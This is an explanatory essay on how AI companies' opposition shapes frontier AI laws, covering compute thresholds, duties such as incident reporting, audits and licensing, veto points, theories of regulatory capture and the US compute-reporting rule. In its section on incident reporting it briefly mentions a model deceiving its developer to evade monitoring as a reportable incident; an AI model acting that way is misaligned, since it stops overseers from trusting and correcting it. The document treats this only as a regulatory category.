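# How Opposition from AI Companies Shapes the Pace and Form of AI Regulation

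## What frontier AI laws require and who has to approve them

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments took it up in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and by late 2026 three US states and the European Union had enacted such laws. AI companies have supported some proposals and opposed others. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by the Washington think tank CSIS. Two years later, bills in California and New York lost their mandatory audit requirements amid industry objections. How much a company's objection affects a bill depends on what the bill requires of the company and how many people must approve it before it becomes binding.

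### Which models and companies the laws cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too loose for a statute. A law has to specify in advance whom it binds, and nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to have dangerous abilities.

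Legislators therefore chose a measure that can be counted, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model falls under the law if its training took more than a set number, called a compute threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without a pause, would need nearly four months to reach that total. Policy papers sometimes write the threshold as operations per second, but it is a total. The EU AI Act puts its heavier duties on models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and lets the European AI Office designate smaller ones.

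California and New York impose their full set of duties only on large developers, which are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the preceding year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in the machine learning literature ties the threshold of 10^26 training operations to catastrophic risk. Supporters of an earlier California bill chose it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Their stronger objection is that the technology has since changed. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performs better the more computing it uses to answer, and a count of training operations leaves that out. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold but still beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would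 prefer the law to cover companies based on, for instance, their yearly spending on AI research. The state laws partly take this approach by including a revenue test.

Outsiders also have difficulty counting the models these laws cover. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that California's law would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. Yet New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names Anthropic among the companies that must register there. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so the public counts are probably too low.

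### The ladder of duties

Seven duties recur in the laws and proposals, and they run roughly from light to heavy.

The most basic requirement is a safety framework, a developer's own written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write one, publish it, review it yearly and comply with it. The duty to comply matters most. Developers still choose their own danger thresholds and precautions, so the law largely turns existing practice into a promise that the state can enforce. The state legislature found that the major developers already had such plans, though not all of them reported enough.

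Incident reporting is more demanding because the company no longer controls the timing. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, as does Illinois, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents are narrowly defined, so a chatbot's wrong answer does not count. Under SB 53, they include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

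Two other duties, compute reporting and registration, require AI companies to inform the government who is doing what. Compute reporting covers large training runs or large clusters of chips, often before a model is finished. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required it in 2023. Registration covers the company itself. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state's financial regulator and renew at least every two years, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for specified failures. Officials can't refuse anything under either duty, but they learn which companies to contact.

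*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require developers to undergo a third-party audit every year. California requires developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, so the audit's independence depends heavily on the law's detailed terms.

A licensing regime would bar a company from training or releasing a model until a public body approved it, whereas the duties described so far let the company go ahead and answer for it later. Official inaction would therefore block the model. Anderljung and colleagues compared licensing with the rules for drugs, banks and air travel. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, which would also cover models stolen before release or used only inside the company. They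 thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

The most stringent measure is the power to order a shutdown. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to switch their models off. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

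This ranking of duties is not strict, because penalties and deadlines can make a light duty burdensome or a heavy one ineffective. Penalties so far are modest. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the law treats as large.

### Who can stop each kind of rule

A veto point is a person or body that can stop a proposal from becoming law by refusing to approve it. Ways of making a duty binding differ considerably in how many veto points they have and how easy the result is to reverse.

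| Route | Who has to agree | Who can undo it later |
|---|---|---|
| US state bill | Committees, both chambers, the governor (or enough legislators to override a veto) | A later legislature, Congress, the courts |
| US federal bill | Committees, the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, the president (or two-thirds of both chambers) | A later Congress, the courts |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president, Congress, the courts |
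| Agency rule | The agency's leadership, after public comment and within powers that a statute already grants | The agency by a new rule, Congress, the courts |
| EU regulation | The Commission, which proposes; the Parliament; and the Council, normally by 15 of 27 governments with 65 percent of the population | The same three bodies by amendment, the EU's Court of Justice |

A state bill can become law in under nine months. California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and was signed on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records the Senate vote as 37 to 0. Even a bill with that much support still needs the governor's signature, and Governor Newsom had vetoed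 SB 1047 a year earlier after it cleared both chambers. In many legislatures, a committee chair can also let a bill lapse without a recorded vote, so opposition at that stage takes little effort and is hard to see.

Ending debate on a bill in the Senate takes 60 votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027. That leaves them four votes short of ending debate and eleven short in the Senate of overriding a veto by President Trump. A company can therefore stop a federal bill without majority support in either chamber if it has the support of 41 senators, or of the president and enough allies to sustain his veto.

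Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. A federal law that sets a ceiling bars states from adopting stricter rules, while one that sets a floor overrides only weaker state laws.

A president can issue an executive order without Congress's approval, but only to direct what the Constitution or an existing statute allows. A successor can also revoke the order without Congress, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025.

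Agency rules take longer because the agency normally has to publish a draft and address comments, but they are usually more detailed than legislation. A company that lost in the legislature can argue its case again during this process. States also use agency rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking authority, and the state's financial regulator has already issued guidance telling developers to file summaries of certain risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

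Similarly, the EU's AI Act states its duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. CSIS describes heated debate over the code's requirement for outside evaluations. The final version exempts models similar to ones already considered safe, as well as developers who cannot find adequate experts.

### Strong, quick, durable and easy to pass

A sponsor wants a proposal to be strong, take effect quickly, stay in force and pass without opposition, but more of one often means less of another. A hypothetical bill illustrates these tradeoffs.

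A state senator drafts a Model Release Bill that would bar companies from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a licence from a new state office, starting ninety days after the bill is signed. The bill is strong and would take effect quickly, but only 17 of the 40 senators support it, and the governor, whose state is home to two large developers, says he will veto it.

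The bill's sponsor replaces the licence with a yearly audit, which brings her to 23 votes. The developers tell the governor that hardly anyone is yet competent to do such audits. He asks for a later start, and she delays it by two years. The developers' trade association then offers to stay silent if the law expires after four years unless the legislature renews it. She accepts, and the bill passes in a weaker form than she drafted.

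She had other options. The governor could have ordered audits, if he had the legal power, but the next governor could have cancelled them. She could also have kept the licence requirement and waited for an accident to change votes in the senate, but that might have taken a month or never happened.

Concessions to developers do not always weaken regulation. A light requirement may last longer than a heavy one because nobody thinks it is worth repealing. An office that registers developers under a mild law will have the staff and records that a licensing regime would later need. And if developers were right about the shortage of auditors, requiring audits immediately would have produced bad ones.

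The American record roughly fits this reasoning. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what the companies were already doing, became law. But these are only a handful of bills, and company pressure is not the only possible explanation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

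### The position in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the Illinois audit duty starts a year later. Congress has passed no frontier statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to the national standard the industry wants, is being rewritten as a minimum that states can exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption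 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate at a Washington panel on 1 December agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about how much of it should be federal. In the European Union, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has since August 2026 been able to fine developers who break them.

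## Find out who can block the law and what it would cost them

Companies block a law by persuading people with the formal power to stop it, such as a committee chair, a governor or 41 senators. Anyone drafting a bill therefore needs to know why those people listen to companies, which companies would oppose the bill, and what each would lose if it passed. A company that would lose little will usually settle for a small concession, while one whose next product is at stake may keep opposing the bill to the end.

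### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

Small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Yet each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending $10. People would also get the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Five companies can agree on a plan in one meeting and will notice if one of them isn't paying its share.

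In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) draws on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that the weight of organised groups predicts political outcomes better than opinion polls do. Callander says an industry's political power depends on the number of voters in its workforce and supply chain, public sympathy, money, and whether its voters live where the electoral rules give them more influence. Frontier AI developers have plenty of money but few employees compared with carmakers. Money may be enough to start with. Callander notes that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

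Lobbying reports give only a rough idea of how hard a company is fighting a particular bill. US law requires companies that do more than minimal federal lobbying to disclose their total spending and the issues they lobbied on every quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill. The reports also largely leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed every American frontier AI law so far.

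In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation as well as resist it. American oil refiners, he argued, wanted import quotas rather than a cash subsidy because every new refinery would have claimed a share of the subsidy, while the quotas went to existing refiners. The quotas raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal deposit insurer's power over new banks had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

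Stigler's best-known claim is that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. An essay in ProMarket calls that sentence an overclaim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, an economist in the same tradition, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies over small ones. Peltzman's milder view is more useful for judging AI laws because, under it, proof that a company gains from a rule does not show whether the public gains too.

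### Why governments hesitate before anyone lobbies them

Governments depend on private companies to invest and hire. Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) recounts the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1982 argument that many reforms therefore bring automatic punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly's example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Each employer can respond by looking after its own budget, without conspiring with the others. Officials who foresee the result may never propose the reform. Lindblom thought this held back change but didn't stop it completely.

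Political scientists call the power that companies get from a country's dependence on their investment structural power, as distinct from the power they get from lobbying. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) reviews research that treats structural power as mutual dependence. Ireland built its economic growth on American technology companies, so Irish governments of different parties had to consider what Silicon Valley wanted, but the companies also came to rely on Ireland's tax policies and its support in EU negotiations. Hungary built its growth on German carmakers, and Viktor Orbán's government kept its bargains with them while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. A company's threat to withdraw investment therefore carries more weight when the country's economy relies more on that company.

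A drafter can also check what a company would have to move to escape the law. A developer can put a planned data centre in another state, so a threat to do so deserves attention when a law would raise the cost of building or running one. Relocating does not help when a law applies to any product sold in a jurisdiction. The EU AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its offices and computers are. A developer would have to give up its European customers to escape the Act, and that threat is much more expensive to carry out.

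### What companies know and who is watching

Officials often have to ask developers for the facts they need to write a rule. Callander describes separate 2024 work with Li in which AI companies know more than policymakers about potential harms. Policymakers find it hard to get this information from the companies because the companies hope to profit from the technology, and more competition among them makes it harder.

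Expertise matters most on issues that few voters follow. Culpepper (2012) sums up his research in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* by saying that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He defines salience as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other political issues (quoted in *Quiet politics*, 2011, a discussion of his book). On low-salience issues, managers rely on their capacity to lobby and on legislators and reporters being ready to defer to their expertise.

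AI regulation can have wide support but low salience, meaning that most people may tell a pollster they favour it but not change their vote over it. Attention to a law also varies over time. Reporters may cover a governor's decision to sign a bill, but few will read the agency's draft definition of an incident six months later. A company that loses the public debate over a bill can win back much of what it wanted while the agency is writing these definitions.

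The record of the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's largest lobbying spenders, supports Culpepper's argument. According to an article in American Affairs, Mark A. Smith studied well over two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The article attributes this to the fact that the issues uniting American business are often prominent ones, where politicians have votes to lose. A letter against a bill may therefore have less influence than its long list of corporate signatures suggests.

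Companies can still win when an issue gets public attention. Culpepper cites Swiss referendums in which business lost on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, contrasts the view that quiet politics favours business with a theory that specialist officials are also strongest when few people are watching, and can use their knowledge to withstand companies. If that theory holds for AI, a government would gain more from hiring people who can test models than from holding another public hearing.

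### What researchers have measured in AI policy

Early research on AI companies' influence relied on insiders and official documents. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts in 2024, and Gorwa and colleagues used freedom of information requests. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reports that these studies identified channels including direct lobbying, agenda-setting, funding, control of information and influence over academics. Such interviews help explain how influence works, but they cannot establish how often it changes a law.

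In 2026, Birhane and colleagues tried to classify the channels of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to govern. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and disregarding existing laws. One is the revolving door between public office and industry. Their examples of it include Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser and shareholder at the AI developer Mistral.

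The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the experts had built while studying capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. This gap suggests that the counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. It also fits Culpepper's account, since quiet lobbying seldom makes the news.

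Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture. They also treat the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, as a narrative that rationalises capture, so a company that was right about a badly drafted rule could receive the same label as one that was bluffing.

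*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less evidence than other commenters' did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. At equal length, comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from universities had 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

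Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a possible division of labour. They conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through information. But a developer's most valuable evidence may be something it has seen in its own systems and that nobody has published, which a citation count would miss. Citation counts also omit any case that companies make in private meetings.

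An agency can reply to a comment in detail even when the comment had little effect. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Which part of the industry would object

Businesses in the AI industry earn money in different ways and would dislike different clauses. The table lists the clauses each group would probably dislike most, judging from what it sells.

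| Group | Main source of income | Clauses likely to cost it most |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with closed models | Subscriptions and paid access to models | Approval before release, audits, disclosure of methods |
| Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights | Related services, advertising or other products | Duties to monitor or switch off a model after release |
| Chip makers | Sales of processors | Limits on large training runs or on chip sales |
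| Cloud firms | Renting out computing power | Duties to identify customers and report what they train |
| Investors | Rising company values | A low size limit, broad liability |

An open-weight developer, for instance, cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A closed developer could meet a shutdown requirement by turning off its own servers, but an open-weight developer might have to stop publishing weights to comply.

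The groups overlap. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Nvidia in both Inflection AI and Cohere. Google develops frontier models, designs chips and runs a cloud business. A company with several interests may support a bill on behalf of one part of its business and quietly resist it on behalf of another, so a drafter should ask which part a lobbyist is worried about.

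Divisions among companies give a government some leverage. Culpepper observes that individual companies, especially the technology giants, have been overtaking trade associations in political influence. He describes research by Scott James on British banking after the financial crisis. Once the large banks realised that David Cameron's government would impose structural reforms, they stopped focusing on their common interests, and each fought over the terms that affected it. An AI bill might divide AI companies in the same way if its sponsor first convinced them that some law would pass.

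Callander would go further and keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with many jobs and a popular message. He also hopes that companies in a divided industry would reveal more about the technology as they lobbied against each other. This is hard to reconcile with his result with Li that competition makes information harder to extract. Both could be true if companies expose their rivals' weaknesses but keep quiet about weaknesses they share. Competing lobbyists would then tell officials a lot about which companies have poor security, but very little about a danger common to all frontier models.

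### What ten million dollars means to two companies

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose complying with an AI law costs $10 million a year for staff, documents and an outside auditor. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. If each company's profit would otherwise be 10 percent of its revenue, the smaller one loses 20 percent of its profit and the larger one loses 0.2 percent.

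The larger company could even gain from the law. Suppose the smaller one closes and $50 million of its sales, a tenth of the total, go to the larger. If the larger company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns $10 million, which covers its whole cost of compliance. A margin of that size is plausible for AI models because, as Vipra and Korinek explain, training a model costs a great deal but running it for one more customer costs little.

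Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Peltzman gives two examples from outside AI. Large drug companies can far more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the reforms' costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Stigler studied an older case, the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long enough for trucks to pose little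 threat, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the differences between states' limits.

A weight limit on trucks can serve the public by protecting roads and also serve railways by limiting their competition. Economists call alliances between such interests "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. AI safety laws could attract a similar mix of supporters. An incumbent's approval of a law is a good reason to read its clauses on costs and market entry closely, but it doesn't make the safety argument wrong, just as the railways' interest in weight limits didn't change the fact that heavy trucks damaged weak roads.

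Callander adds that the first companies in a market also gain political influence first, and could use it to protect their technology. They can hold off policymakers and lobby for standards that suit their own methods and exclude a rival's. Later companies foresee this and copy the incumbents' approach, leaving other approaches unexplored. Callander considers this a pure loss, unlike when an industry sticks with a technology because it has learned to use it well.

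Callander's argument is theoretical, and the compute threshold fits it only loosely. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that counting training operations misses models that do more of their computing while answering. The threshold therefore favours a newer method over an older one, the reverse of what Callander would expect. But OpenAI, an incumbent, introduced o1, which is one of these models, so it is hard to say which companies benefit.

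Unlike the fixed $10 million, some costs grow with a company's size. If a new model would add 10 percent to a company's revenue and official approval delays it by three months, the company with $50 billion in revenue loses $1.25 billion and the one with $500 million loses $12.5 million. Each loses 2.5 percent of its yearly revenue. A large developer can therefore be sincere both in welcoming a duty to publish documents and in opposing a duty to wait for permission, so its support for the first is weak evidence of how it would respond to the second.

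### Whether size limits remove the suspicion

The California and New York laws impose their full set of duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which weakens the theory that incumbents could use the laws to crush start-ups. The $10 million cost in our example would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 million, but that company is far below the threshold and would avoid most of the cost.

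The exemption fits Stigler's argument that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulators tend to give them better terms. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

The laws could still hurt medium-sized companies. A developer with $499 million in revenue avoids most of the cost, but one with $501 million pays all of it and could lose a fifth of its profit. Incumbents could gain if the laws burden rivals of that size. A start-up controlled by a large company also gets no exemption, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

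The cost of training keeps competitors out, as well as the cost of compliance. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 chips nearly four months at full speed, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. Chips rarely work at full speed, so the actual cost would be higher. A $10 million compliance bill would add less than a fifth to the cost of that run, and proportionally less once salaries, data and failed experiments are included.

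The suspicion is more plausible in the European Union, because the AI Act's heavier duties start at 10^25 training operations and have no comparable revenue test. On the same assumptions, the computing for such a run would cost about $5.6 million, so $10 million in compliance costs would more than double the total. The EU code's exemptions from outside evaluation reduce the burden somewhat, but a small European company that trains a large model still has more reason to worry about fixed costs than a Californian start-up does.

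### How to tell a useful warning from a tactic

An objection can be both self-interested and correct. Developers may know that a required test doesn't work or that a deadline is impossible, and a legislature that dismisses everything they say will write worse rules. A few checks can help legislators tell such warnings from attempts at delay.

The easiest way to test a company's objection is to compare it with what the company already does. The California Legislature found that the major developers had safety frameworks before the state required them. A company with a published framework can't credibly claim that having to write one would stop its research. It could still argue that a legal duty to follow the framework would encourage companies to make vague promises, because ambitious ones are easier to break. This is a real weakness in the law, and a drafter could respond by specifying what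 a framework must contain at minimum.

Useful objections also tend to identify a clause and a consequence, whereas "regulation stifles innovation" gives a drafter nothing to correct. If a company complains that too few people are competent to audit frontier models, an official can count the qualified firms, ask what they charge and set the starting date accordingly. The objection was probably informative if the company accepts the audit once the sponsor moves the date, but the company probably wanted delay if it immediately finds a new reason to oppose the audit.

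Rivals can provide another check on a company's claims. If a closed developer confirms an open-weight competitor's complaint about a shutdown duty, it is more believable because it is speaking against its own commercial interest. If every company that would bear a burden reports it and every other company doubts it, officials need evidence from somebody else.

A company's past predictions would be the best guide to whether its warnings are credible, but there are few to check for AI laws. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. ChatGPT was still available in Europe when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. This is only partial evidence against the warning, because negotiators had changed the text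 in the meantime and Altman had warned of leaving only if OpenAI could not comply.

Predictions about failed bills cannot be checked. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody will learn whether it would have driven developers out of California. The most demanding bills have drawn the most serious warnings and have also tended to fail, which means the most important warnings are the least likely to be tested. The laws that did pass are recent. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge its effect on where companies do their research.

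Fixed compliance costs pushed smaller banks out of business after Dodd-Frank. This example, from Peltzman, suggests taking the warning that an AI law will hurt small developers more seriously than other warnings. It is worth checking with a calculation like the one above, using the size limit in the bill.

Illinois offers a better test because its audit requirement starts in January 2028. If there are too few competent auditors, developers will struggle to hire them, fees will be high, or the audits will be poor. State officials could ask each large developer now to predict in writing what an audit will cost and how long it will take, then compare those predictions with the first year's audits.

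## Compute reporting: what it asks of companies and why they resist it

Compute reporting lets a company continue its training runs and keep operating its computing clusters, so it burdens the company far less than a licence would. The United States dropped its reporting requirement in January 2025, while the European Union has one in force. The main American trade associations asked for a lighter version of the US requirement but did not ask the government to abandon it. Proposals that also cover chip makers and cloud firms have drawn more opponents.

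### How reporting works

A developer starts by counting the operations it uses to train a model. The US Commerce Department proposed counting rules in the Federal Register (2024). A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and later stages such as reinforcement learning count along with the original training run. A cluster is measured by the most operations per second its chips could perform, whether or not anyone is using them.

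Developers, cloud firms and chip sellers each see a different part of a training run. The developer knows what it is training. The cloud firm knows who rented its chips and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations, but it usually can't see what the customer is computing. The chip seller knows its buyer but may lose track of the chips after a resale. A government that collects reports from all three can compare them instead of having to trust the developer.

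The 2024 proposal would have required developers and cluster owners to email a quarterly notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs US export controls. The notice would have listed the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything unclear. A company that had reported once and had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

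The questions would have covered the security of the training run, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Commerce especially wanted to know about dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Officials could have used the answers to plan defences or to press a company for better safeguards. They might have learned of a training run months before it began, but they would have needed another law to stop it.

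### An example: 20,000 chips for 90 days

The size of a training run, measured in operations, is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips reach (utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds. For example, a developer that runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would use about 6.2 × 10^25 operations if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40 percent.

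20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

This run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on its fifteenth day but ends at 62 percent of the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer later spent another 55 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips and utilisation, the model would cross the American threshold too.

Outsiders seldom know these figures, so they often use a rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training data), then by six. A model with 700 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6.3 × 10^25 operations, almost the same total. But an error of a fifth could easily put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

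The American threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, which would take 100,000 of these chips, far more than the 20,000 in the example. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Officials would therefore have learned from cluster reports which sites could train a covered model within about a month, even if nobody had announced plans to train one.

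### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters that were housed in a single data centre, had fast internal connections and could perform 10^20 operations per second.

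The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the country's defence. Commerce already used this power to survey other industries. The department argued that makers of military equipment increasingly depended on AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. This argument is easier to accept for questions about computing capacity than for questions about a chatbot's safety tests. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, called the order a misuse of emergency powers and wanted Commerce to withdraw the rule.

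On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It did not publish its proposed rule to make this reporting an ongoing requirement until 11 September 2024. At that time, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all or virtually all existing models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

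The trade associations concentrated on how often companies would have to report. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) supported the government's aim but asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also wanted one or two reports a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only one. All three said Commerce had underestimated the work, which it put at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the teams that run the computers, test the models and forecast customers' demand.

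Even if the work took ten times as long as Commerce expected, the cost would be small for a large developer. At $200 an hour, 3,330 hours would cost about $670,000, or 0.13 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. A start-up that trains a model with 10^26 operations has already spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, despite SIIA's worry about start-ups. The cost of staff time is therefore a good reason to simplify the form, but it doesn't explain determined opposition well.

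Some commenters wanted more reporting. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Chaudhry asked for fuller information on safety practices, a confidential channel for companies' workers and a chip registry.

### What the order's speed gained and lost

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. It was one of 78 presidential actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*. On 23 January, Trump signed a new order on AI. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) says the new order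 required his advisers to find any actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy.

Biden used an executive order, which did not need the votes of 60 senators, and companies received a mandatory survey within three months. The order also had a lasting influence on state law. CSIS credits it with inspiring the high training thresholds in later American bills, so the 10^26 figure stayed in use after the original reporting requirement ended.

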